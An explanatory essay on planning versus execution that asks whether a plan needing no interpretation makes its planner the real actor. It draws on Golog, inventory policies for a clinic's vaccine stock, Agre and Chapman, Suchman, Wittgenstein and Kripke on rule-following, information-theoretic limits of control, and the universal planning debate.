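# Whether a Plan Detailed Enough to Need No Interpretation Makes the Planner the Real Actor

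## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out before acting which actions will achieve a goal. A planning system takes a description of the current state, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for an arrangement of those actions that leads from the current state to the goal. Something else, such as a robot arm, a piece of software or a person, then carries out the plan. People divided planning from execution in this way long before computers existed. In both cases, one can ask how much of the result to attribute to the planner and how much to whoever or whatever carried out the plan.

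The answer seems to depend on how detailed the plan is. "Build me a house" leaves nearly every decision to the builder. An architect's drawings leave far fewer, and a file of movements for a bricklaying robot leaves none. The robot moves its arm to the coordinates in the file, so any error in the file becomes an error in the wall. A plan this detailed is a program, and the robot running it decides nothing. Yet the house it builds has a kitchen that faces south because somebody wanted it to. Whoever wrote the file may therefore seem to have made every decision, which would make the planner the real actor and the robot a tool. Whether this is right matters because some people think an AI that only writes plans would be safe, since it never acts.

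Programmers of robots face this question when they choose how much of a plan to specify. Golog, a language for controlling robots and other agents, lets a programmer write a rough program and leave the system to fill the gaps. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that the programmer can keep complete control by using only deterministic instructions, or can write a program that picks one action after another until some goal holds, which amounts to an ordinary planning problem. Most programs fall somewhere between. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) gives the first extreme as *a*₁; …; *a*ₙ, a list of actions, and the second as "while ¬φ do π*a*", which means that as long as the goal φ does not hold, the system picks some action *a* and does it.

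The labour of execution varies along the same line. A nearly deterministic program takes very little search to execute, according to De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, and the search comes to resemble planning as the programmer leaves more open. Somebody has to do the working-out, then, either the writer beforehand or the executor on the spot. (Working things out on the spot, instead of looking them up in the plan, is *run-time search*.)

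### Who does what, and how much is open

A *planner* is the system or person that searches for a plan and writes it down. An *executor* is whatever carries the plan out, from a thinking person to a simple mechanism. An *interpreter* is an executor that applies fixed rules to each instruction and adds no judgement. In *What are plans for?*, a critique of the view of plans as programs, Agre and Chapman (1988) write that such an executor may not fill in a missing step, swap one action for another or change the order. It checks its sensors only when a condition in the plan refers to them, and when it gets into trouble it gives up and returns control to the planner.

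An interpreter in this sense need not be stupid. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing explained digital computers by describing a human computer, a clerk who calculates from a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them in any detail. The clerk may have opinions about the sums and still be an interpreter, as long as those opinions don't affect what the clerk writes down.

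*Granularity* is how finely a plan specifies the actions it calls for. *Discretion* is the range of choices that the plan and everything the executor has observed still leave open to the executor. The ConGolog paper contains a small program for clearing a table, in which the executor chooses a block on the table, picks it up, puts it away, and repeats until the table is bare. Neither the program nor what the executor sees on the table determines which block comes first, so that choice is within the executor's discretion.

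Finer plans usually leave less discretion, but not always. "Order 150 doses" is a coarse instruction. A new employee would have to work out the dozen smaller acts it involves, such as finding the form, looking up the supplier's code and signing, but a machine with one fixed routine for placing orders would have nothing to work out. So whether a plan calls for judgement depends on what its executor can already do by rote. Agre and Chapman make the same point about the planner, who must give a dumb executor every detail but can give a smarter one a less detailed plan.

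*Responsiveness* is how much an executor's actions vary with what it observes along the way, regardless of who wrote the rule for varying them. It is easy to mistake for discretion. A thermostat with the rule "heating on below 18 degrees, off above 20, otherwise no change" may switch a dozen times one day and not at all the next, and nobody could write out the sequence in advance. It is very responsive but has no discretion, because whoever chose the rule settled what should happen at every temperature. A musical box has neither property, since it plays the same tune whatever happens around it. A person whom a conjuror asks to pick any card has discretion without responsiveness, because nothing they could observe bears on the choice.

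A *fixed sequence* lists actions to be carried out in order, whatever happens along the way, as in a musical box. A *conditional plan*, such as a thermostat's rule, has branches that match actions to observations. Either is a *fully specified plan* if it leaves its executor no discretion.

Full specification requires slightly more than the absence of open choices, though. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog*, hold that deliberation should produce a plan that can be interpreted without further deliberation. Such a plan may include sensing, branches and loops, but at every stage its executor must know the next step from what it knew at the start and what its sensors have reported since. One of their examples includes the instruction to do *a*, and then *b* if φ holds and *c* if it does not. This leaves no choice open, but an executor that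 cannot find out whether φ holds will get stuck after doing *a*. The plan "Order from the district store if it has stock, otherwise from the regional one" has the same problem if the executor has to telephone the district store to check its stock and nobody answers.

### A clinic that wants 200 to 400 doses

Suppose a clinic wants to have between 200 and 400 doses of a vaccine in stock all winter, because it may have to turn patients away if it has fewer and will end up throwing doses out if it has more. It starts the winter with 400 doses, uses at most 50 a week, and receives any order it sends on a Monday before the next Monday. Here are three plans for the clinic.

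Version A is one line: "Keep us supplied." It does not mention the range, so whoever receives it must first find out what "supplied" means at this clinic. De Giacomo and colleagues warn in the IndiGolog paper that a program can be so general that working out how to execute it is as hard as achieving the original goal. Version A comes close to that limit because it leaves nearly all of the planning to the recipient.

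Version B is a page of steps for an assistant to follow. The assistant counts the doses every Monday and, if stock is running low for the time of year, orders enough to last a sensible period, ignoring unusual months when working out recent use. The assistant also passes on any doses that will expire before the clinic needs them, and rings the district office about a serious shortage. On most Mondays an assistant could follow these steps without much thought, but "low", "sensible", "unusual" and "serious" all call for judgement.

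Much of the craft of logistics lies in eliminating such words. USAID's *The Logistics Handbook*, a guide for people who manage health supplies, replaces "running low" with the number of months the stock will last, calculated by dividing stock on hand by average monthly consumption. A store that has 3,000 blister packs of a malaria medicine and gives out 1,290 a month has enough for 2.3 months. The average normally covers the latest three months. But malaria is seasonal, and three months of figures will mislead at either end of the season, so the handbook suggests that using six months, or comparing with the previous year, may work better. Somebody still has to judge which months to use, though this is a smaller judgement than deciding whether stock is "low".

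Version C removes that too. WHO's *Mid-Level Management Course for EPI Managers* (2017) has managers of immunisation programmes calculate a safety stock, a reorder level and a maximum level, and then the size of the order. Inventory theorists study a similar rule, the (*s*, *S*) policy, under which a manager with *x* units in stock orders *S* − *x* if *x* is below *s* and nothing otherwise. In version C, *s* is 300 and *S* is 400. In the worst case, a Monday count of exactly 300 triggers no order. By the next Monday the count has fallen to 250, which triggers an order for 150, and stock reaches its lowest point of 200 before the delivery arrives. Stock also cannot exceed 400, because each order only tops it up to that level.

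### The plan as a program

Researchers in generalised planning, who look for one plan that solves many problems, have an exact notion that fits version C, the *planning program*. It is a list of instructions numbered from 0. Each instruction is an action, a conditional jump or an end marker, and the last is always an end marker. *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2023) describes the program's execution by a pair (*s*, *i*), where *s* is the current state of the world and *i*, the program counter, is the current line number. An action changes *s* and adds one to *i*. A jump go(*i*′, !*y*) leaves *s* unchanged and moves the counter to line *i*′ if *y* is false, or to the next line otherwise. Execution stops at an end marker, and an interpreter needs no other rules.

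The smallest example in *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge* (Segovia, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2016) is a five-line program that leads to the corner (0, 0) of a grid. Line 0 lowers *x* by one, and line 1 jumps back to line 0 unless *x* is zero. Lines 2 and 3 do the same for *y*, and line 4 ends the program. The program produces three moves along one axis and two along the other when it starts from cell (3, 2), and the same program produces a different sequence from another cell. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of lines. With ten candidate instructions for each line, there are 100,000 possible five-line programs, so the planner may need a long search to find a program that an interpreter then runs without searching.

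Version C takes six lines:

```
0. count the stock and call the result x
1. if "x is below 300" is false, go to line 3
2. order 400 - x doses
3. wait until next Monday
4. if "winter is over" is false, go to line 0
5. end
```

(In the textbook setting only the program's own actions change the world. In the clinic patients change it as well, which is why line 0 has to come round every week.)

These lines don't include the goal. A planning program solves a problem if it stops in a state where the goal holds, but the goal is part of the problem the planner received, and the interpreter's rules don't use it. The clinic asked for 200 to 400 doses, but the number 200 does not appear in version C. An interpreter running version C would keep sending orders to a supplier that had closed in December.

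The program also omits the reasons for the other two numbers. A planner with good data could choose *s* and *S* by cost. *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints* (2023) recounts Herbert Scarf's 1960 proof that, under certain assumptions about the costs of ordering, holding stock and running short, an (*s*, *S*) policy has the lowest expected cost. The planner does all the weighing of shortage against waste when calculating the two numbers, and the program receives only the results. If the supplier then caps the order size, the policy may no longer be the best one, and nothing in the program's six lines would detect the change.

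### The safety argument and its two hard cases

The *planning-only safety argument* is the claim that an AI which outputs plans and takes no actions avoids the dangers of an AI agent. It has three premises:

1. An AI system does harm through action, by changing something in the world.
2. A planner's only output is text.
3. Someone else decides what to do about the text.

If all three hold, a planner cannot do harm by itself, because its plan can lead to damage only through somebody else's decision. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes such an arrangement, in which AI systems suggest options and people choose among them, though he grants that the line between adviser and agent can blur because clients act on advice.

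The argument faces a challenge at both ends of the scale of detail. Suppose first that the AI's plans are like version A. Then the planner has done very little, and the executor must do the planning over again. A competent assistant can manage this for a clinic's vaccine stock, but anything much harder would need a very capable executor, quite possibly another AI, and that AI would be acting. The argument is only about the planner, so it gives no assurance about the executor.

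Suppose the plans are like version C. The only decision between the text and the orders is whether to start the program, and after that nobody decides anything until spring. The planner's text fixes the size of every order for every count. The challenger asks what protection it offers that the planner "only" produced text, when the text needed nothing but a machine to run it. A plan chosen slowly and carefully can also still call for fast action. Drexler observes that American nuclear strategy, developed over decades, provides for swift and overwhelming counterstrikes.

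### Two meanings of "real actor"

How much the challenge proves depends partly on what "the real actor" means. It could mean the source of the choices, which is the party that settled which action follows which observation. It could also mean the party that pursues the goal, or the one that answers for the result. Pursuing a goal requires more than settling the choices, because it involves *goal-directedness*, which is selecting actions or plans because of the outcomes one expects from them.

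Agre and Chapman use an example from a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. A planning system might make a four-step plan that ends with a kick, which its executor performs because its program counter is at four. Their own program, Pengi, makes no plans. It performs the same kick because it detects from the layout of the board that the kick will probably kill the bee. The two kicks look identical to an onlooker. Explaining why the first system kicked requires going back from the counter to the planner, which makes the planner the source of the choice. Whether the planner intended to kill the bee is a separate question that the counter's value can't settle.

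The two meanings can pick out different parties. For example, a logistics student might write version C as coursework and post it online, where the clinic's pharmacist finds it and runs it. The student made every choice in the program but has never heard of the clinic and wouldn't expect a call about a shortage in February. The pharmacist wanted the 200 to 400 doses and will get that call, but chose only to run the program. The student is the real actor if the term means the source of the choices, but the pharmacist is if it means the one who pursues the goal and answers for the result.

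## How much interpretation a detailed plan still needs

An interpreter can run version C without deciding anything, provided it can carry out each line. But line 0 is "count the stock", and something has to connect those words with the boxes in the clinic's refrigerator. If that takes judgement, version C still leaves some interpretation to its executor, and a longer program might too.

Agre and Chapman doubt that a plan can ever be detailed enough to need no interpretation. They contrast two views of what plans are for. On the plan-as-program view, a plan directly determines what its user does, and "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb" ("executive" means executor). On the plan-as-communication view, which they favour, using a plan is like following another person's instructions. The user keeps deciding what to do next, with help from the plan and from other things such as the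 layout of the equipment, a scratch pad or a string tied round a finger. Working out what the plan means in the present situation can take any amount of thought.

They suspect that the word "execution" made the first view look obvious. Executing an order means carrying it out with hardly any room for variation. AI researchers took the word mainly from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, and came to think of a plan as a nearly complete list of what its executor will do.

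### Four doubts about plans as programs

One of Agre and Chapman's four doubts is that such plans are too hard to find. If plans are programs, then planning is automatic programming, and no algorithm can answer every question about what a program will do. Chapman had also proved several discouraging results in 1987 about how much computation planning requires, and these get worse quickly as actions are described more realistically. But the difficulty of finding a plan gives no reason to think that the plan, once found, leaves its executor anything to decide.

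Events that nobody predicted cause a different problem. Early planning systems worked in tidy simulated worlds, where a list of actions could provably achieve a goal. In the real world, a planner can add a branch for each uncertainty that it foresees and the executor can detect, but it will miss others. Someone about to walk through a kitchen door to fetch a pen may find the door closed, or may notice a pen on a desk just outside. Agre and Chapman call the closed door a contingency and the nearer pen an opportunity. Opportunities are harder to test for, because nothing goes wrong to draw attention to them. If a neighbouring clinic closed in January and offered 100 free doses, nothing in version C would lead an interpreter to accept them. The interpreter would count, compare and order as before, without pausing, so the plan would still be fully specified, though worse than it could have been.

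A dumb executor would also need a completely detailed plan, and Agre and Chapman take it as generally agreed that no system could produce one for realistic tasks. The usual remedy is a library of subplans, each with a contract specifying what it will take care of. Whoever writes version C can then put "order 400 - x doses" and leave the form and the supplier's code to a subplan. But a subplan must fulfil its contract whatever the circumstances, which makes it very hard to write. Somebody also has to write the library, which brings in another author.

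The remaining doubt is about what a plan's symbols refer to. A plan for stacking blocks may contain the action PUT-ON(A,B), and an executor must first find out which of the objects in front of it are A and B. This is easy if every block has a bar code. Telling apart the bags at an airport, the cars in a car park or the turns on a highway often takes work, and almost any piece of knowledge may help. Of the four doubts, this one counts most directly against full specification. A planner can't remove it by writing more, because a longer plan contains more symbols, each of which has to be connected to something in the world.

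### Three blocks in Boston

Agre lived about three blocks from a subway station in Boston, and the route between them is hard to describe without a map. He and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area one sentence of directions, and all three found the station easily. The directions were to go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. The station would then be on their left.

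Much of what a walker needs is missing from these directions. "The door" means the front door of the building, and "down" doesn't mean downhill. No sign near the crossing identifies Essex Street. This bothered the three walkers, but they all went the right way. "Left up the hill" refers to another street, the Avenue de Lafayette, because its hill is the only one in view from the crossing. To reach the avenue, a walker has to go a short way to the right around a fence, and then has to cross the avenue. A parking lot comes before the first right, and the walker must not mistake it or a driveway for a street.

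The directions also omit what city people already know, such as how to cross a road, where it is safe and legal to walk, what a subway station looks like, and how to get new directions when lost. Some of this knowledge overrides the directions. For example, a sensible walker won't go to the end of the street if it is full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

Agre and Chapman found the same thing in videotapes of people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player called "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn at once, and neither regarded this as disobedience. There might be a monster on the right that would shoot the player in the back, or a wall on the left until the next doorway. A program interpreter given the same instruction would have walked into the wall. One player went past the turning to pick up an energy pod and then came back. When the only sensible turn was to the right,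 the listener might assume the speaker had mixed up the two words and turn right without comment.

Agre and Chapman suggest from such cases that every plan depends on innumerable understandings that its maker and user share. Three people finding a station are too few to establish that. Their success shows how little a planner has to write for an executor who knows cities, but it doesn't show how much the planner would have to write for one who doesn't. A list of coordinates, for example, would settle which street is the first right without a view of the hill, though it would not settle what to do about the slush. Agre and Chapman leave open whether robots must use plans as people do. An executor with a lot of general knowledge, such as a language model, could fill many of the gaps as a person would, but it would then no longer be an interpreter.

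### Plans as resources

Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had reached a similar view in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) while studying how people use an office photocopier. Suchman begins by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the side of the boat. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course.

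Suchman claims that all action is at bottom like the Trukese navigator's, a response to conditions as they arise, however carefully somebody planned it. People use plans to think about what to do and later to explain what they did, but what they actually do depends on circumstances that no plan contains. A European navigator with a perfect chart still has to handle the helm when a gust hits the boat. Suchman therefore sees a plan's vagueness as suited to its purpose rather than as a fault for scientists to correct, because the plan's user will be able to see details that its maker couldn't.

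Suchman argues that even a patient writer could not put down all the missing background. She draws on an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set for students. They had to report a short conversation, writing what people said on the left of the page and what the speakers understood by it on the right. Garfinkel kept asking for more accuracy and clarity, and finally told the students to assume that he would know only what he could read literally on the page. They gave up and complained that the task was impossible. In Suchman's view, continuing would not have helped, because every explanation they wrote added something further to explain.

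That is a strong objection to writing down everything two people understand. A planner has the easier task of writing down enough for one particular executor. Garfinkel played a reader who took nothing for granted, and no explanation could be enough for such a reader. The question is what makes an explanation enough for other readers, and whether the same thing can make it enough for a machine.

### Rules for applying rules

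The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein posed this problem about rules of any kind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considers someone who hears the word "cube" and pictures a cube. The picture alone doesn't settle how to use the word. Pointing to a triangular prism seems like a mistake, but it is easy to imagine a method of projection, a way of matching pictures to things, on which the picture does fit the prism. Adding a diagram of the right method doesn't help, because people could apply the diagram in different ways. Later in the book, Wittgenstein states the result as a paradox, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since every course of action can be made to agree with the rule.

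The philosopher Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version of the paradox in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke imagines a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quaddition*. Quaddition gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57, and 5 otherwise. The person's past calculations all fit both. If the person appeals to a more general rule for adding, the sceptic can give that rule a deviant reading too.

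The same could happen with version C. Suppose a clerk takes "400 - x" to mean 400 minus *x* when *x* is at least 250, and 5 when it is less. At the clinic's normal rate of use, the Monday count never falls below 250, so the clerk sends the right order every week for years. Then an epidemic brings the count down to 180, and the clerk orders 5 doses instead of 220. Adding a line to version C to explain that a minus sign means taking one number away from another might not help, because the clerk could misread "taking away" in the same way.

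Wittgenstein thought that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that their grasp shows in what they go on to do. He did not conclude that nobody ever follows a rule. A pupil learning to write the numbers from 0 to 9 copies examples and is corrected, and the effect of further explanation depends on how the pupil reacts. Explanation works with most pupils and can then stop.

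A machine can end the regress more directly. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaces the clerk's book of rules with a table of instructions in the computer's store, and a part he calls the control ensures that the machine obeys them correctly and in order. The control needs no rule book of its own because, Turing writes, it "is so constructed that this necessarily happens." A certain pattern in the store causes certain circuits to operate, so the regress ends without anything in the machine having to understand a minus sign.

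However, "necessarily" is too strong for a physical device. Wittgenstein noticed that people talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, forgetting that parts bend, break off and melt. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, traces these remarks to kinematics, the general science of machines that the engineer Franz Reuleaux developed in the nineteenth century. Reuleaux treated a machine's parts as perfectly rigid, so their shapes and arrangement determined all their movements. Similarly, a fully specified plan determines what its executor does only if the executor's parts work as they should.

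Kripke objected to that "should". Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument with an invented function called nultiplication, which agrees with multiplication for every number below some enormous limit and gives zero beyond it. No real device could reach the limit, so a device that multiplies correctly for as long as it runs has also nultiplied correctly. One cannot answer that it would multiply if it never broke down, because a device breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and its physics does not include what it is supposed to do. People seldom notice the problem with ordinary computers, because the designers' intentions settle which program the machine is meant to run. Edward Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), replies that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid Kripke's criticism without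 circular reasoning.

Version C doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the machine's circuits will send a particular order whichever theory is right. The designer's intentions matter when someone asks whether it was the right order. Suppose the machine orders 5 doses whenever the count is below 250. This could be a circuit fault, or a limit the designer added to prevent runaway orders after a bad scan. The machine would behave the same way in both cases, so the pharmacist would have to ask the designer which it was.

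### The builder's share of the choices

Interpretation therefore ends at the instructions a machine is built to carry out and at the sensors that supply its observations. The machine's builder chooses both, and a planner has to start from those choices. Turing notes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the basic operations vary from machine to machine. One machine may multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation, while another can do nothing more complicated than write down a 0.

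In version C the most important of these choices are hidden in the word "stock". Suppose the clinic buys a scanner that counts the doses in the refrigerator by reading their labels. Whoever built it decided whether to include expired doses. Say it includes them and 60 doses have expired. On a Monday when the scanner reports 300, version C orders nothing, although the clinic has only 240 usable doses. A week later, at the highest rate of use, the scanner reports 250 and the clinic has 190. Version C now orders 150 doses, but usable stock can fall to 140 before they arrive, well below the 200 the clinic asked for. If the scanner instead counted boxes of ten, it would report a full refrigerator of 400 doses as 40, and version C would order 360 more.

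The logistics student who wrote version C made no mistake in either case. Let *w* be the state of the refrigerator, *h* the scanner's way of turning it into a count, π the plan and *e* the ordering machinery's way of turning an instruction into a delivery. The clinic ends up with

*e*(π(*h*(*w*))).

The student wrote only π, and the builder settled *h* and *e*. So if "the real actor" means the source of the choices, a fully specified plan may have at least two real actors, its planner and the builder of the machine that runs it. An executor with discretion would be a third.

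The photocopier Suchman studied shows how such a choice can go wrong without anybody noticing. Its computerised help system displayed one instruction at a time and used sensors to check whether the user had complied. Two users wanted four copies of a document of several pages. The display showed an instruction to place all the originals in the document handler, but they put in only the first page, probably because earlier copiers had taken pages one at a time. The sensor could detect paper in the handler but not whether it was the whole document, so the machine went on to the next step and made four copies of page one. One of the users then replaced the first page with the second, expecting to repeat the procedure. The machine was still at the step for removing the originals, and its sensor still detected paper, so the display kept showing the instruction to remove them while the user waited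 for the copying to start.

The builder's share depends on how much each built-in instruction does. If a machine has a single button marked "Keep us supplied" that runs the six lines of version C, then version A is a fully specified plan for it, but the planner settled almost nothing and the builder settled the size of every order. A planner can take choices back by using smaller instructions, for instance by having the scanner report each label separately and listing in the plan which labels count. This shrinks the builder's share, but never to zero, since at least one instruction has to work simply because the machine was built that way.

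A planner who knows how the machine works can also allow for it. A student who knew that the scanner included expired doses could have added a line to subtract them, or chosen to leave them in and so adopted the builder's choice. The builder makes choices independently of the planner mainly when the planner doesn't know what the builder decided or has no instruction that can change it.

### Where full specification is realistic

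Software comes closest to a plan that needs no interpretation. In a program, *x* stands for a number in the computer's memory, so nobody has to work out what it refers to. Engineers have also made the computer's physical states easy to tell apart. Turing points out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that everything moves continuously, and even a light switch passes through positions between on and off. But these positions can be ignored for most purposes, and anyone with reasonably accurate knowledge of a computer's current state can predict its later states reasonably well. Outside such machines, tiny differences can make later events much harder to predict. In Turing's example, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

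A bar-coded warehouse extends some of this order to physical things. Its staff make the plan's symbols easy to apply by sticking a label on every box when it arrives. They do in advance the identification that Agre and Chapman thought a dumb executor could not do. The method works as long as the labels stay on the right boxes and the contents don't change. If somebody leaves a box of vaccine in the sun and puts it back in the refrigerator, the scanner will still count it, even though the heat may have spoiled the vaccine.

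Most of what matters in streets, airports and car parks has no label that a plan could refer to. Image-recognition software can now identify many of the cars, bags and turnings that Agre and Chapman gave as hard cases, so a plan for an executor with a camera can refer to them directly. This moves the work of interpretation to the people who trained the software, whose examples affect whether it treats a turning as a street or a driveway. The planner may never learn how they distinguished the two.

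Even the clinic's program depends on such a decision at line 4, which sends the interpreter back to the start unless winter is over. A clock can mark the end of winter by date, and whoever sets it might choose the last day of February. If patients are still coming in during a cold April, the program will have stopped ordering weeks earlier.

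## How large a plan must be to cover every situation

Version C covers a whole winter in six lines, however many patients turn up. Few problems allow such a short plan. A planner who has to prepare for every situation and leave the executor nothing to work out may have to write far more, sometimes more than any machine could store.

### Why a fixed sequence is not enough

A plan that ignores what happens along the way can be much shorter, but it can't guarantee that the clinic's stock will stay within the desired range for more than four weeks. Such a plan would be a list of twenty orders, one for each Monday of a twenty-week winter. The clinic uses between 0 and 50 doses a week, so after *t* weeks the highest and lowest possible stock levels are 50*t* doses apart. Orders fixed in advance raise both levels equally, so they can't narrow the gap. After five weeks the gap is 250 doses, but the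 desired range is only 200 wide.

Engineers call control without observation *open-loop* and control that uses observation *closed-loop*. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much observation can add. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x*. If *N* states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ *N* bits, so four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits and a known state has none. Let *X* be the state before the controller acts and *C* the action it takes. Their *mutual information*, *I*(*X*; *C*), is the number of bits by which knowing the action would reduce uncertainty about the state. It is zero for an open-loop controller, whose actions don't depend on the state. The limit is

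Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where Δ*H*(closed) is the entropy that closed-loop control removes and Δ*H*(open) is the most that open-loop control could remove.

For example, a dial is equally likely to point to 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a controller can only turn it by some number of places, with 0 following 3. Turning it without looking leaves the four positions equally likely, so the entropy stays at 2 bits. If a sensor reports one bit, whether the dial points to 2 or 3, the controller can turn the dial back two places when it does and otherwise leave it alone. The dial then points to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the entropy falls to 1 bit. With a second bit from the sensor, the controller could set the dial to 0 every time.

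Touchette and Lloyd (2004) give a short proof of the limit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They group the cases in which the controller takes the same action *c*. Within a group the action never varies, so the controller does no better than a blind one starting from the same states, and it removes at most Δ*H*(open) from the group's entropy *H*(*X*|*c*). Averaged over all actions, the final entropy is at least *H*(*X*|*C*) − Δ*H*(open), and ignoring which action the controller took cannot lower it. Subtracting this from the starting entropy *H*(*X*) shows that the controller can remove at most Δ*H*(open) plus *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*), which is the mutual information between *X* and *C*.

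For the limit to hold, Δ*H*(open) has to be the best that blind control can do from any starting distribution, not just the system's current one. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, shows why with a system whose state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller names the right string, the state becomes 00000. If it names a wrong one, the state becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A controller that can see which one it is always produces 00000 and removes 1 bit. A blind one guesses wrongly half the time and adds about 2.5 bits. One bit of observation therefore improves on blind control in the same situation by about 3.5 bits. The limit still holds because the best blind control can do in this system is remove 0 bits, which it does from a known string, and the sighted controller removed 1 bit,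 which is no more than 0 + 1.

Some actions make observation unnecessary. If the supplier swapped the clinic's refrigerator every Monday for one holding exactly 400 doses, a fixed sequence would work all winter, because the swap would produce the same stock whatever was there before. The clinic's orders only add to the existing stock, just as turning the dial only shifts it from its current position. Removing uncertainty does not guarantee success, however. A rule that brought the stock to exactly 30 doses every week would leave nothing uncertain but would be useless to the clinic.

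The limit also affects how much a planner must write. The mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so a plan that uses *b* bits of observation must choose among at least 2^*b* actions. One observation is seldom enough. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which every available action spreads nearby states further apart. If the spread doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one new bit per step to keep the state within the same bounds. After twenty steps, it could have received any of about a million sequences of observations.

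### Counting the branches

A planner could prepare for each series separately by writing a conditional plan in the form of a tree. The tree starts with one action, which the executor takes before it has observed anything. If each step can then bring any of *k* observations, the tree needs *k* actions for the second step, *k*² for the third, and so on. Over *T* steps, the number of places where the planner must write an action is

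1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*T*−1) = (*k*^*T* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With two possible observations and twenty steps, the plan must list 1,048,575 actions, which a computer can handle easily. With ten possible observations, it must list about 1.1 × 10¹⁹, and a planner writing a million actions a second would need about 350,000 years to finish.

The clinic's stock count can take up to 401 values, from 0 to 400. A tree that allowed for every value on every Monday would need about 3 × 10⁴⁹ actions, yet version C needs only six lines. First, the right order depends only on the latest count, so all histories that end with the same count can share a branch, which reduces the tree to a table of 401 rows. Second, the rows follow a pattern, so "order 400 - x doses" can replace all the rows below 300. Both reductions depend on facts about the clinic. If the best order also depended on how quickly stock had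 fallen in each earlier week, far fewer histories could share a branch.

### The universal planning debate

A table that gives an immediate action for every possible situation is called a universal plan. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed such plans for robots whose work other people or events might disrupt. Whereas an ordinary plan commits the robot to one course of events, a universal plan compactly represents all the ordinary plans for a goal, and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot carries out. If somebody sabotages the robot's work, the robot looks up its new situation and continues from there. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, noted that such plans closely resemble process control programs, the software that runs industrial plants.

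In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) argued that universal plans would nearly always be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, which are actions the agent can carry out immediately. The definition excludes a table whose entry for some situation is "think about it and decide what to do". He supported his claim by comparing the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could store them.

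Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each report yes or no, and *a* actuators that each switch on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2^*n* situations. In each of them the plan calls for one of 2^*a* combinations of actuators, so there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) universal plans. Now suppose that a circuit of *g* logic gates stores the plan. Each gate has two inputs, and there are 16 possible types of gate. The circuit has 2*g* gate inputs and *a* actuators to connect, each of them to one of *g* + *n* signals, so there are at most 16^*g* (*g* + *n*)^(2*g*+*a*) circuits. With a single actuator, there are enough circuits for all the plans only if

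4*g* + (2*g* + 1) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ 2^*n*.

Allowing for every possible plan requires circuits of about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg puts the size at around 2^*n* gates for *n* sensors. A logarithmic factor makes the requirement somewhat smaller than that, but it still nearly doubles with each new sensor. Smaller circuits would not be enough even for most plans. With 20 sensors and half the required gates, fewer than one plan in 2^500,000 has a circuit.

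Simplifying the actions makes little difference, because even a circuit that only determines whether the robot acts has this problem. Better sensors can solve it, but they may do so by taking over the planner's work. Ginsberg's example is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, had found a universal plan for it, but he assumed sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first to clear a given block. In the extreme case, a sensor would report "take action 1 now" and the plan would consist of obeying it, so whoever built the sensor would have made all the choices.

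Ginsberg also doubted that everyday problems were simpler than average. Schoppers had motivated universal plans with the example of a baby who wanders around knocking over a robot's blocks. Ginsberg imagined trying to stack two blocks while the baby keeps moving the first one. After a few attempts, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice might depend on where the baby is and even whose baby it is, since it is easier to discipline one's own. In chess, a player who sees how to win the opponent's queen can wait to consider the opponent failing to move it until that happens. A universal plan must include a reply to every possible move, even the bad ones. Ginsberg concluded that an agent should observe and think before acting. He did not object to preparing for every reasonably likely contingency, as long as the agent could plan again when something else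 happened.

Schoppers and David Chapman, a critic of the plan-as-program view, replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine*. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described a universal plan as a cache, a store of answers that saves working them out again. A larger cache uses more space but reduces the average time to choose a response. Schoppers found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable and argued for using more space than Ginsberg would.

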